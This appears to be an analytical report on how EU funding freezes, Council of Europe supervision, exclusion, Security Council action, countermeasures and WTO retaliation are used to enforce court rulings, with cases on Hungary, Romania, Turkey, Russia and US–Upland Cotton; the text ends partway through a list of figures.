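On 15 December 2022 the Council used the Conditionality Regulation for the first time, suspending €6.3 billion of Hungary's cohesion funds. According to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*, it did so because of weak safeguards against corruption, conflicts of interest and systemic irregularities in public procurement. The Council also barred new EU grants to the public interest trusts through which Viktor Orbán's government had reorganised most universities. As a result, students and researchers at these universities, who had no say in the policy, lost access to the exchange programme Erasmus+ and the research programme Horizon Europe.

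The Commission had proposed to suspend €7.5 billion. The governments reduced the sum in the same week that Hungary lifted its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies. They could cite reforms Hungary had begun, including a new Integrity Authority to detect misuse of EU funds, but the timing made the reduction look like part of a trade.

A suspension can turn into a permanent loss. The EU can put a suspended yearly commitment back into its budget for only two more years, and after that the state can no longer claim it. Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. By 2026, only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion remained to be released. Two such yearly losses would roughly account for the €2.1 billion difference.

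In April 2026 Péter Magyar won a large enough majority to change the constitution. On 29 May, within weeks of taking office, he and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) reports that von der Leyen credited Hungary with strengthening the Integrity Authority, phasing out the trusts, and deciding to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join the office for years.

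By late November 2026 the €16.4 billion stood as follows:

- **Recovery money, €10 billion.** Hungary made its first and only payment request on 30 September. The Commission found that it had met 126 of 127 milestones and targets, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. The exception was a report on the effectiveness of tax rules. Таралеж's *Европейската комисия одобри отпускането на близо 10 млрд. евро за Унгария* (2026) expected payment by the end of the year, with a minimal deduction.
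- **Cohesion money under the Conditionality Regulation, €4.2 billion.** The Council ended the 2022 measures in October and reopened Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, as Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported.
- **Cohesion money under the Charter condition, about €2.2 billion.** The Commission still withheld it because of the asylum system, the child protection law and academic freedom. Antena 3 reports that Hungary promised to settle these matters by the end of the year.

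Funds can be released before they are paid. Világgazdaság's *Karnyújtásnyira vannak az uniós milliárdok, de a Tisza-kormánynak még ezt az egy* (2026) cited treasury data showing that nearly all the EU money Hungary had received since the election came from programmes already running under Orbán, and none from Magyar's agreement.

The deadline also put pressure on the Commission. The recovery facility closes at the end of 2026, and states had to complete their milestones by 31 August. Magyar said in June that officials in Brussels had already regarded Hungary's share as lost, according to Daily News Hungary. The previous government had prepared only enough projects to claim about €2.6 billion. The reforms of courts and procurement were real, but Hungary and the Commission also rewrote the investment part of the plan so that Hungary could finish it in time.

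### The €10.2 billion released to Orbán

The Commission had released funds on disputed terms once before. In May 2023 Orbán's parliament passed a judicial reform to meet the Charter condition. On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary's courts were now sufficiently independent and made about €10.2 billion of cohesion funds available. Eucrim's *Spotlight AG* notes that the Commission never published the decision. An EU summit on opening membership talks with Ukraine began the next day. Orbán had threatened to block the talks, but he let the other leaders approve them.

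In March 2024 the European Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. On 12 February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general, whose role is to give the Court an independent opinion before it rules, recommended that it do so. *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises her view that the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and the state is applying them effectively. She says the Commission must also show that the state has satisfied each condition, so that courts and citizens can check its decision.

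Népszava's *Az Európai Unió Bíróságának a főtanácsnoka szerint Magyarország a már felszabadított EU-s* sets out the Advocate General's criticisms of the Commission. She said it had allowed payment before some reforms took effect, without adequate reasons. She also said it had not looked closely enough at the independence of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, or at whether Hungary had removed the obstacles to judges referring questions to the Court of Justice, and had neglected other legislation that could undo the reforms. The concern about references was justified, since judges and litigants went on fighting the Kúria over EU law long after the money was released.

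Members of the European Parliament suspected a bargain over Ukraine. Daniel Freund, a German Green who campaigned for the lawsuit, called the release illegal and politically motivated, according to Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*. The Commission told the Court in October 2025 that it had to release the funds because Hungary had met the technical steps set in advance. After Ćapeta's opinion, it repeated that it had assessed the reforms thoroughly, as Radio Tavisupleba's *ევროკავშირმა 10 მილიარდ ევროს შეცდომით მოუხსნა გაყინვა და უნგრეთს გადაურიცხა* reported. Balázs Orbán, an adviser to the prime minister, instead accused Brussels of using legal instruments to blackmail Hungary for opposing Ukraine's membership.

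Ćapeta rejected the Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because she found it insufficiently substantiated. That seems right on the evidence. Orbán's conduct at the summit is consistent with a trade of funds for a vote, but also with a legal decision that officials hurried to finish before a difficult meeting. Ćapeta's demand for reasons on every condition would help more than an inquiry into motives, because the Commission would find it harder to make such a trade if it had to publish a justification that a court could review.

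Her standard would also make the 2024 release of funds to Poland difficult to defend, since the Commission relied partly on promises there too. The Commission paid both Poland and Hungary before their reforms were complete, though critics usually accuse it of being more lenient with Tusk than with Orbán. It had better reasons to trust Tusk's government, which wanted to restore the courts, than Orbán's, which had weakened them. But good intentions do not meet a condition that requires a law, and a Polish president who opposed the reforms was able to stop them after payments had begun.

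eucrim's *Case C-225/24* listed no judgment as of August 2026. If the Court annuls the decision, Hungary may have to repay what it received. René Repasi, a member of the European Parliament and professor of EU law, told Politico that the Commission could deduct the sum from other payments to Hungary. The bill for a favour to Orbán would then go to Magyar.

### Romania and the €770 million

Hungary and Poland were in open conflict with the EU over their courts. Romania's government wanted its recovery money, but the Constitutional Court twice complicated its efforts to get it.

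The plan required Romania to reform the generous pensions of judges and prosecutors by 28 November 2025. The threat of losing money led parliament to pass a law in early December that capped these pensions at 70 per cent of final net salary and gradually raised the retirement age to 65. Despite the threat, the Constitutional Court did not keep to the Commission's timetable and postponed its ruling on the law five times. In February 2026 the minister for European projects said that the delay would cost Romania €231 million (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania set to lose EUR 231 million in PNRR funds*). The court then upheld the law by six votes to three. *Romania’s top court finally validates law to curb magistrates’ super pensions* puts the possible loss at €293 million.

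The second dispute was about an integrity law, also a milestone, with €770 million at stake. Under one provision, elected officials can lose their seats if they are found to hold incompatible positions, which threatened Dominic Fritz, the German mayor of Timișoara. President Nicușor Dan and members of parliament challenged the law. In Decision 883, of 17 August 2026, the Constitutional Court upheld the provision, but the ruling obliged parliament to amend the law before the end of the month (Radio Romania International, *Reactions to a CCR ruling*, 2026).

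On 24 August Manfred Weber and Valérie Hayer, who lead the centre-right and liberal groups in the European Parliament, wrote to von der Leyen asking her to make the €770 million depend on what happened to the law. They argued that Fritz holds his office directly under EU law, because Article 22 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets EU citizens stand in local elections wherever they live in the Union, and that the Commission could therefore act if Romania removed him.

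Pîrvulescu (2026), in *Nobody Called Karlsruhe Captured*, agrees that something is wrong with Decision 883 but objects that the letter treats a contested and badly reasoned judgment as the work of a captured institution. His title refers to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which defied the Court of Justice in 2020 without losing its reputation for independence. A critique in Verfassungsblog (2026) shows how to attack the decision on legal grounds alone. Romania's constitution states that laws act only for the future, so in the author's view the court should have had no difficulty striking the provision down.

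Pîrvulescu's distinction is sound, because even a plainly wrong judgment does not show that someone controls the judges. The letter also overstates the argument from Article 22. The article gives foreigners the right to stand for election on the same conditions as nationals, so a rule that removes Romanian mayors too would not obviously breach it. If the provision targets Fritz in practice, the Commission can bring infringement proceedings and let the Court of Justice decide. Weber and Hayer could answer that he might lose his office years before any judgment, and that the Commission would lose the leverage of the €770 million when the recovery facility closed.

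The Commission had not publicly taken up their demand by mid-November. It approved most of Romania's fifth payment request, worth €2.67 billion, but withheld money for six unmet items, including rules on renewable energy and support for small firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU withholds part of €2.67b funds for Romania over unmet reforms*. None of these items concerned the Constitutional Court. The Commission was still assessing Romania's sixth and final request. The partial payment weakens one complaint from Budapest, since it shows that the Commission also withholds recovery money from governments with which it has no rule-of-law dispute.

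### Did money change the laws, or did elections?

The order of events suggests that elections did more than withheld funds to settle these disputes. In Hungary, Orbán's government let about €2 billion expire rather than meet the EU's demands on corruption, and Magyar agreed terms within weeks of replacing him. In Poland, the Commission released the money after the government changed but before the laws were changed.

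Financial pressure had some effect on governments that resisted. PiS closed the Disciplinary Chamber under pressure from the withheld funds and the daily fines. Orbán created the Integrity Authority and passed the 2023 judicial reform, which he had shown no sign of wanting before the EU withheld the funds. The concessions were limited, since both governments gave up institutions or rules they could do without and kept enough influence over the courts or the prosecutors for the dispute to continue.

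The freeze may also have helped to change the governments. The Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026) describes an economy that had stagnated for years, and Magyar told voters that the money had not come because of corruption. If enough of them believed him, the freeze helped to vote the government out. This is plausible, but nobody can separate the freeze's effect from everything else that turned Hungarians against their government after 16 years. A freeze can also help the government it targets if voters blame the EU for the missing money.

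Magyar's record since the election is a better test because it allows a comparison of two issues under the same government. He wanted most of the court and procurement reforms anyway, but without the August deadline he would have had less reason to finish them in one summer. On asylum, he largely shares the old government's view, and by late November withholding €2.2 billion had done no more than the daily fine to change the law. The comparison is not exact, because less money was at stake on asylum. Still, it suggests that withholding funds makes a willing government act faster and can win partial concessions from an unwilling one, but seldom makes a government abandon a policy it values.

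The recovery facility, the largest single source of this pressure, closes at the end of 2026. The Commission has proposed stronger rule-of-law conditions for the seven-year budget that starts in 2028. Any government can veto that budget, including one that expects to fail the conditions.

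## Political supervision, suspension of rights and exclusion

When a government ignores a judgment of the Strasbourg Court, the other Council of Europe governments can press it to comply, suspend some of its rights as a member or, as a last resort, exclude it. The Council has no farm subsidies or recovery grants to withhold.

### Supervision by other governments

Article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to abide by final judgments against them and makes the Committee of Ministers responsible for supervising compliance. The Committee consists of the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 member states, usually represented by their ambassadors in Strasbourg. The losing state sends the Committee a plan covering compensation, any individual measures, such as freeing a prisoner, and any general measures, such as changing a law. The Committee examines the most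 serious cases at quarterly meetings, in which the state under examination takes part as a member. It closes a case when it is satisfied that the state has complied. Until then, it can adopt decisions urging the state to comply or deploring its failure to do so.

At the end of 2025, 3,889 cases against member states awaited full implementation, according to the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers* (2026). Of these, 1,162 were leading cases, which call for general measures to prevent further violations, and 526 of those had been pending for more than five years. The Committee closed 949 cases during the year. Romania Insider's *Romania shows progress in European Human Rights Court rulings, report says* lists the largest backlogs: Ukraine with 904 cases, Turkey with 445, Azerbaijan with 397, Italy with 318 and Romania with 287.

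A case can remain pending without the state refusing to comply. Ukraine had 97 cases closed in 2025 despite being at war, and Romania, despite its backlog, had more closed than any other member. Many of the old cases concern slow courts or bad prisons, which even a willing government may need a decade to fix. Azerbaijan, by contrast, has sent the Committee nothing since 18 March 2025, and the Committee has responded by encouraging it to resume the dialogue.

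### Sending a case back to Strasbourg

Since 2010 the Committee has had one stronger measure, under Article 46(4). If it considers that a state is refusing to abide by a judgment, it can give the state formal notice and then ask the Court whether the state has failed in its obligation. A referral needs the votes of two-thirds of all the governments entitled to sit on the Committee, which was 32 of 47 at the time of both referrals so far. If the Court finds a failure, it sends the case back to the Committee to consider what to do next.

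The procedure includes no fine. The governments that drafted it expected the political pressure of a second judgment to be enough.

The Committee of Ministers first used infringement proceedings in the case of Ilgar Mammadov, an Azerbaijani opposition politician who planned to run for president. Police arrested him in February 2013 after he blogged about riots in Ismayilli, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. On 22 May 2014 the Strasbourg Court found that the real purpose of his detention was to silence or punish him for criticising the government. Azerbaijan kept him in prison, and on 5 December 2017 the Committee referred the case back to the Court. An Azerbaijani appeal court released him on conditions in August 2018. On 29 May 2019 the Grand Chamber, the Strasbourg Court's largest formation, held unanimously that Azerbaijan had failed to comply with the first judgment.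 Azerbaijan's Supreme Court acquitted him in April 2020, and the Committee closed the case that September.

Mammadov stayed in prison for more than four years after the first judgment and left eight months after the referral, so the referral probably helped. But he had already served five and a half years of his seven-year sentence, so the government gave up little by releasing him. The acquittal is better evidence, because Azerbaijan could have kept the conviction in place after releasing him.

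The second referral has failed so far. Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman who funded civil society groups, has been in custody since October 2017 over the 2013 protests against plans to build on Gezi Park in Istanbul. On 10 December 2019 the Strasbourg Court found no reasonable suspicion against him and called for his immediate release. Bianet's *Osman Kavala* recounts that a Turkish court acquitted him in February 2020, but police detained him again on other charges before he could leave prison.

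The Committee referred Kavala's case to the Grand Chamber on 2 February 2022. On 25 April, while the case was pending, an Istanbul court convicted him of attempting to overthrow the government and sentenced him to life without parole. On 11 July the Grand Chamber held, by 16 votes to 1, that Turkey had failed to carry out the 2019 judgment. Turkey's top appeal court upheld the conviction the following year.

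Kavala had meanwhile brought a new application, and on 25 August 2026 the Grand Chamber ruled for him by 15 votes to 2, according to Bianet's *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber’s judgment* (2026). The Grand Chamber called the proceedings a flagrant denial of justice, held that his conviction was void under the Convention and ordered Turkey to release him at the earliest possible date. The Committee's decision of 16 September, *H46-39 Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)* (Council of Europe, 2026), gave Turkey until 14 October to report how it would release him. On 13 October the court that had convicted him refused to free or retry him.

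That court reasoned that Strasbourg is not an appeal court and that Kavala had not exhausted his remedies in Turkey, since his complaint to the Turkish Constitutional Court was still pending. The Grand Chamber had already rejected the second argument because of the Constitutional Court's delays. Bianet's *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti* (2026) reports that a higher Istanbul court nevertheless accepted that argument on 13 November. Kavala, who is 69 or nearly 69, has been detained for more than nine years.

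The Turkish constitution is a poor excuse for keeping Kavala in detention. Article 90 gives human rights treaties priority over conflicting statutes, and no provision requires his detention. Mehmet Uçum, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's chief legal adviser, relies on judicial independence instead. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تركيا ترفض قراراً جديداً للمحكمة الأوروبية لحقوق الإنسان بالإفراج عن كافالا*, he argues that national courts decide whether to comply with Strasbourg, and he hinted that Turkey might leave the Convention. The same newspaper reports that Erdoğan has vowed not to free Kavala while he governs. If so, a referral that only adds another judgment is unlikely to change Erdoğan's mind.

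Political supervision also covers prisoners other than Kavala. In the Council of Europe's *H46-42 Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey (Application No. 14305/17)* (2026), the Committee again called for the release of Demirtaş and Figen Yüksekdağ, who once led Turkey's main pro-Kurdish party. It noted that the other applicants in that group were already free.

On 30 October the Committee criticised the refusal to release Kavala and asked Turkey for more information before the December meeting, as LB.ua's *Туреччина не буде звільняти активіста Осману Кавалу всупереч рішенню ЄСПЛ* (2026) reports. The Committee had promised to consider further action by that meeting. On 3 December, in separate cases about life sentences that cannot be reviewed, it found that Turkey had made no progress and gave it until the end of 2027 to report, according to Kurdpress' *درخواست شورای اروپا از ترکیه برای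 ایجاد سازوکار «حق امید» برای اوجالان*. That timetable makes it easy for a government to delay.

### Russia lets its own court decide

Russia went further than Turkey by writing the refusal into its law. Ninety-three members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court whether Russia had to carry out Strasbourg judgments that conflict with its constitution. The court ruled on 14 July 2015 that the Convention remained binding, but that Russia could, as an exception, decline to execute a judgment if this was the only way to avoid violating the constitution's fundamental principles. It reasoned that a treaty may be constitutional when a state ratifies it, but that judges may later interpret it in a way the state could never have accepted.

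The court cited Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in support, but that exception concerns how a state consented to a treaty, not how a court later interprets it.

A law of 14 December 2015 set up a procedure for applying the ruling. The justice ministry could ask the Constitutional Court whether Russia was able to execute a particular judgment, and if the court decided it was not, Russian authorities could take no steps to execute it. The Venice Commission objected in 2016. It accepted that a national court may rule out one way of executing a judgment, but said the state must then find another.

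The first test was *Anchugov and Gladkov*, a case that two convicted murderers had won in 2013. Article 32 of the Russian constitution denies the vote to everyone serving a prison sentence, and the Strasbourg Court held that this blanket ban violated the right to free elections. The ban is in a chapter that Russia can change only by adopting a new constitution. On 19 April 2016 the Constitutional Court held that Russia could neither lift the ban nor do anything for the two men, but it suggested that parliament could reclassify some milder forms of custody so that people serving them kept the vote. Russia introduced a sentence of compulsory labour outside prison, and in 2019 the Committee accepted this and closed the case. Britain reached a similarly modest compromise over its own ban.

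The second case was about money. Yukos had been Russia's largest oil company until the state pursued it for unpaid taxes and sold off its main production unit. In 2011 the Strasbourg Court found that Russia had imposed some penalties retroactively and had collected the debt with disproportionate haste. It did not find that the prosecution had a hidden political purpose. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay the shareholders €1.87 billion, its largest award at the time. (The much larger arbitration award to Yukos's majority owners belongs to separate proceedings.)

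On 19 January 2017 the Constitutional Court held that Russia could not compensate the shareholders of a company that had evaded taxes on a huge scale, because doing so would violate the constitutional principles of equality and fair taxation. This objection is much weaker than the one about prisoners. The constitution has an express rule on prisoners' votes, but the court had to derive a rule against paying damages for retroactive penalties from general principles. A court could use the same method to find a constitutional obstacle to almost any expensive judgment.

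In July 2020 Russia wrote the power into its constitution. The amended Article 79 provides that Russia does not execute decisions of international bodies based on treaty interpretations that conflict with the constitution. By then the Constitutional Court had blocked only the two judgments, and the government soon showed that it could refuse to comply without going through that court. In February 2021 the Strasbourg Court ordered Russia, as an interim measure, to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The justice minister called the order unlawful, and Navalny remained imprisoned until his death in an Arctic prison three years later.

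### Votes withdrawn, money withheld

The Council of Europe had already tried suspending some of Russia's rights. Its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, cannot legislate but elects the judges of the Strasbourg Court and the organisation's secretary general. On 10 April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Assembly took away the Russian delegation's rights to vote, hold leading posts and observe elections. Russia kept its seat on the Committee of Ministers.

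The Russian delegation walked out and later stopped presenting its credentials. In June 2017 Russia also stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year, roughly 7 per cent of the organisation's budget. Its officials said that judges whom the Assembly had elected without Russian votes had no legitimacy in Russia.

The Assembly had intended to put pressure on Russia, but the organisation was now under pressure itself because it faced cuts. By mid-2019 Russia would have been in default for two years, and the Committee could then suspend it for non-payment. Thorbjørn Jagland, the secretary general, warned that if Russia left, its people would lose access to the Strasbourg Court. In June 2019 the Assembly voted 118 to 62 to change its rules so that the Russians could return with full rights. Russia then paid, but did not give up Crimea.

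Russia made no concession on the annexation of Crimea while its voting rights were suspended. Restoring those rights did not lastingly improve its respect for judgments either, since the constitutional amendments followed within thirteen months. The dispute also showed that the Council of Europe had less financial leverage over Russia than the EU had over Poland and Hungary, because the Council wanted Russia's money, whereas Poland and Hungary wanted the EU's.

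### Article 7 of the EU treaty

The EU can also suspend a member's voting rights for breaching its values, under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, even if the member has not defied any particular judgment. The accused state does not vote, so at present 26 governments decide. There are three stages:

1. **Finding a clear risk of a serious breach.** A third of the members, the European Parliament or the Commission can propose this. The Council decides by four-fifths, or 21 governments, after hearing the state and obtaining the Parliament's consent. It can also make recommendations.
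2. **Finding a serious and persistent breach.** A third of the members or the Commission can propose this. The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, must be unanimous, again with the Parliament's consent. Abstentions do not prevent a decision.
3. **Suspending rights.** The Council can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote, by a reinforced qualified majority of 72 per cent of the governments deciding, representing 65 per cent of their population. The state remains bound by all its obligations.

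The state can lose its vote only after the second stage, which a single friendly government can block. The Commission opened the procedure against Poland on 20 December 2017, and the Parliament did so against Hungary on 12 September 2018 by 448 votes to 197. Viktor Orbán had already promised to veto sanctions against Poland, and the Polish government offered Hungary the same protection. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American constitutional scholar, proposed taking both states to the second stage together so that neither could veto sanctions against the other. The treaty excludes only "the Member State in question" from the vote, so the Court of Justice would probably have had to decide whether her plan was lawful. Orbán lost his Polish ally when Donald Tusk won the 2023 election, but Robert Fico, who had just returned to power in Slovakia, said he would block any punishment of Hungary.

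The Council did not complete even the first stage, which does not require unanimity, so an ally's veto cannot be the explanation. It heard Poland several times but never voted, and the Commission withdrew the case on 29 May 2024, after the change of government. The Council had held eight hearings on Hungary by May 2025, but it had still not voted when Hungary's voters removed Orbán in April 2026. Governments were reluctant to condemn a colleague whose support they needed on the budget or on Russia, and some probably feared that a formal finding without a sanction would only show their weakness. This is one reason the EU turned to freezing funds, which a single ally could not block.

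No procedure in the EU treaties allows the other members to expel a state. It can only leave by its own decision.

### Russia's exclusion

Under Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Statute, the Committee of Ministers can suspend the representation of a member that seriously violates the rule of law or human rights and ask it to withdraw. If the member does not withdraw, the Committee can end its membership. These decisions require two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, so a single ally cannot block them.

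The Committee suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 15 March Russia announced that it was leaving, and on 16 March the Committee ended Russia's membership with immediate effect. The invasion led the other governments to begin the procedure, which they had not done over Yukos or Navalny.

After its exclusion, Russia remained bound by the Convention until 16 September 2022, and the Strasbourg Court still decides complaints about acts before that date. The Council of Europe's *European Court of Human Rights finds Russia violated rights of children* (2026) describes one such judgment, about children taken from institutions in Crimea. According to the Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain* (2026), a summary of the supervision record, Russia is still legally obliged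 to implement the relevant judgments. However, under laws it enacted in June 2022, Russia will not implement any that became final after 15 March that year.

The effect on Russian cases was immediate. The Committee closed 133 in 2021, three in 2022 and none in the next three years, according to the Council of Europe. By the end of 2025, 3,025 were pending, almost 44 per cent of the Committee's caseload, and Russia owed more than €3 billion including interest. Awards against Russia from 2016 to 2025 total only about €371 million, so the Yukos case must account for most of the debt.

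### Keeping a defiant member or letting it go

Exclusion ends a state's future breaches of a treaty by ending its obligation to respect it. Someone whom the Russian police tortured in August 2022 can still apply to the Strasbourg court, but someone tortured that October cannot. The government that caused the problem loses some prestige, while its citizens can no longer take new abuses to the court. They can still complain to United Nations bodies, but those bodies' findings on individual complaints do not bind Russia in the way a Strasbourg judgment did.

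The figures give some support to Jagland's argument for keeping Russia in. From 2016 to 2021 the Committee closed 1,287 Russian cases, and in most of them the applicants had received their compensation or other redress. A few judgments led to changes in the law. After one on overcrowded prisons, for example, Russia let prisoners claim compensation in its own courts for bad conditions from 2020. But only 63 of the 1,287 were leading cases, and the number of leading cases pending rose slightly over those years. Membership mostly led the government to pay individuals without fixing the causes of the violations. It did least for people such as Navalny, whom the government regarded as a threat.

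Those who think tolerance does more harm worry about its effect on the other members. If a government can ignore a judgment for years and keep its vote, others learn that compliance is optional, and the Court loses authority even in states that would have obeyed it. Tolerance also lets a government present itself as a member in good standing of a human rights organisation while it imprisons its critics. In *Türkiye* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its partners call the Kavala case a defining test for the Convention system and complain that the Council of Europe has yet to take meaningful action, but they do not ask it to expel Turkey.

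Russia's record supports part of this argument. The Assembly conceded in 2019 to keep Russia as a member, and within three years Russia had amended its constitution to resist international rulings, refused to free Navalny and invaded a fellow member. The concession gave Russians little more than three further years of the Convention's protection. But nobody has shown that Russia losing its seats in the Assembly would have changed Vladimir Putin's plans, so blaming the invasion on the concession would go too far.

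The evidence that defiance spreads is thinner. Turkey began to defy the Kavala judgment a few months after Russia regained its votes, but Erdoğan had his own reasons. Excluding Russia did not make the others more obedient. Turkey sentenced Kavala to life in prison six weeks after the exclusion, and Azerbaijan broke off contact with the Committee in 2025, about a year after the Assembly refused its delegation's credentials. But other governments could hardly learn from Russia's exclusion that disobeying judgments is punished, because Russia was excluded for a different reason.

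The older case of Greece gives supporters of exclusion more encouragement. Its military government left the Council of Europe in December 1969, when the other members were about to suspend it. The regime fell in 1974 and Greece rejoined within months. The Council had not endorsed a dictatorship in the meantime. But the junta fell because of its disastrous intervention in Cyprus, and Greeks had no recourse to Strasbourg while their country was outside the Council. A state the size of Russia may also stay out for much longer.

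Russia should probably have faced a serious penalty well before 2022, though not necessarily exclusion. For the three weeks between the invasion and its expulsion, Russia had no representation in the Committee or the Assembly, but the Convention still bound it and its people could still apply to the Court. This kind of suspension affects the government first. The Committee could suspend Turkey in the same way over Kavala by a two-thirds vote. Turkey might respond by denouncing the Convention, which takes six months' notice, and more than 85 million people would then lose access to the Court, as Russians did.

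## Retaliation by other states and seizure of assets

Outside the EU and the Council of Europe, a state that loses an international case usually has no grants or seat that other states could take away. The winner can ask the UN Security Council for help, retaliate, or try to seize the loser's property abroad. These methods work much better against a weaker opponent than a stronger one.

### Nicaragua and the Security Council

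Under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, a state that has won a case at the ICJ may turn to the Security Council if the loser does not carry out the judgment. The Council may then, "if it deems necessary", make recommendations or decide on measures. According to Ferrer Lloret, it has never used this power.

Nicaragua tried to invoke Article 94 of the UN Charter when the United States went on financing the Contras despite the ICJ's judgment of 27 June 1986. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1986), proposed by five members, called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the secretary-general to keep the Council informed, but contained no sanctions. On 28 October eleven members voted for it, and France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained. The United States, a permanent member, vetoed it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement,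 but that rule does not mention Article 94.

In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Seven Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1986), the American ambassador, Vernon Walters, argued that the ICJ never had jurisdiction. The Court's Statute leaves that question to the Court, but Walters replied that no court can assert jurisdiction without a basis for it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later used much the same ultra vires argument against the EU Court of Justice. Walters had a veto in the Council, so he did not need a constitutional court's support. Thailand's ambassador said that before acting under Article 94, the Council, a political body, would have to decide the legal question of whether a state had failed to perform its obligations.

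Violeta Chamorro, who won Nicaragua's 1990 election with American support, later dropped the country's claims against the United States. Ferrer Lloret records that Mexico sent the Security Council three letters about American non-compliance with *Avena* and received no answer. The Council did help carry out a 1994 judgment that gave Chad a strip of desert occupied by Libya. It sent nine observers to watch the withdrawal, but both states had agreed to that, and the Council did not rely on Article 94(2) of the UN Charter.

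### What a wronged state may do on its own

A state needs no permission to be unfriendly. It may recall its ambassador, stop voluntary aid or restrict trade that it never promised to allow. Lawyers call this retorsion. A countermeasure goes further and suspends an obligation, for example under a trade or aviation treaty. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's body of legal experts, set out the generally accepted rules:

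- **Who may act.** The injured state may take countermeasures, and only against the state responsible for the breach.
- **Purpose.** The aim must be to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. The injured state should choose measures it can reverse, and must end them once the other side complies.
- **Proportionality.** The measures must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake.
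- **Forbidden measures.** A state may not use force, violate fundamental human rights, take reprisals that humanitarian law prohibits or breach any other peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which no state may depart. It must also respect the inviolability of diplomats and embassies, and any procedure the two states have for settling the dispute.
- **Procedure.** The injured state must first demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once where delay would defeat its rights, for instance by freezing assets that the wrongdoer is about to withdraw. It must suspend its measures if the breach has ceased and a court with power to bind both sides is hearing the dispute in good faith.

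The injured state does not have to respond in kind, but its response must be proportionate. When France stopped Pan Am from switching passengers to a different-sized aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris, the United States suspended all Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted this in 1978, even though it probably cost the French more, because a principle of American aviation policy was at stake as well as one airline's revenue. Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the river. The ICJ agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty, but held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its share of a common resource.

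A state takes countermeasures at its own risk, because it becomes the wrongdoer if it has misjudged the original breach. The Commission also acknowledges that inequality between states makes abuse more likely. A small country may be entitled to suspend a trade agreement with a large one, but it would often suffer more than the large country from doing so.

Countermeasures work better when several states act together, but the law is less clear on whether states that have not been injured may take them. The International Law Commission called the practice "embryonic" and left the question open. Treaties can also rule out countermeasures. The EU treaties do, which is why the Czech Republic took Poland to court over the Turów mine instead of blocking Polish exports.

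### Authorised retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members retaliate, but controls when and how much. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Ruling.** A panel, usually of three people, decides whether a member has broken the trade rules, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. The ruling becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they do unless all of them object, including the winner.
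2. **Deadline.** The loser gets a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than 15 months.
3. **Compliance review.** If the loser changes its rules and the winner considers the change inadequate, a second panel decides, and its ruling is also open to appeal.
4. **Arbitration on the amount.** If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner asks for permission to retaliate. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount, which should normally match the trade the winner is losing.
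5. **Suspension of concessions.** The winner withdraws benefits it had granted the loser, usually by raising tariffs. It should start in the sector where the breach occurred. If that is impracticable or ineffective, it may cross-retaliate, for example by suspending protection for patents and copyrights in a dispute about farm goods.

The system generally gives no compensation for the years before retaliation starts, so the loser gains by using every step.

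The United States did so in *US–Upland Cotton*, which Brazil began in 2002. American cotton programmes cost $5.1 billion in fiscal year 2002, although the harvest was worth only $2.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil's WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program* (2011). Some payments rose when the market price fell, so farmers had little reason to plant less, and the extra cotton pushed the world price down further. Brazil also challenged export credit guarantees, chiefly GSM-102, under which the US government insured loans to foreign buyers of American crops for a fee that the law capped at 1 per cent.

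A panel ruled for Brazil in September 2004. Congress ended one cotton subsidy in 2006 and later closed two smaller guarantee schemes, but kept the main price-linked payments. In June 2008 the Appellate Body confirmed that the United States had not done enough to comply. Brazil asked for the right to impose $2.681 billion in retaliation, and in August 2009 the arbitrators allowed $294.7 million for the periods they examined, about 11 per cent of the request, as White & Case (2009) reported.

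Part of the award was a formula, however, so the amount could grow. Using data for 2008, Brazil calculated that it could retaliate by $829.3 million:

- $147.3 million a year for the cotton payments, which was fixed.
- $682 million for GSM-102, which varied with the use of the scheme.

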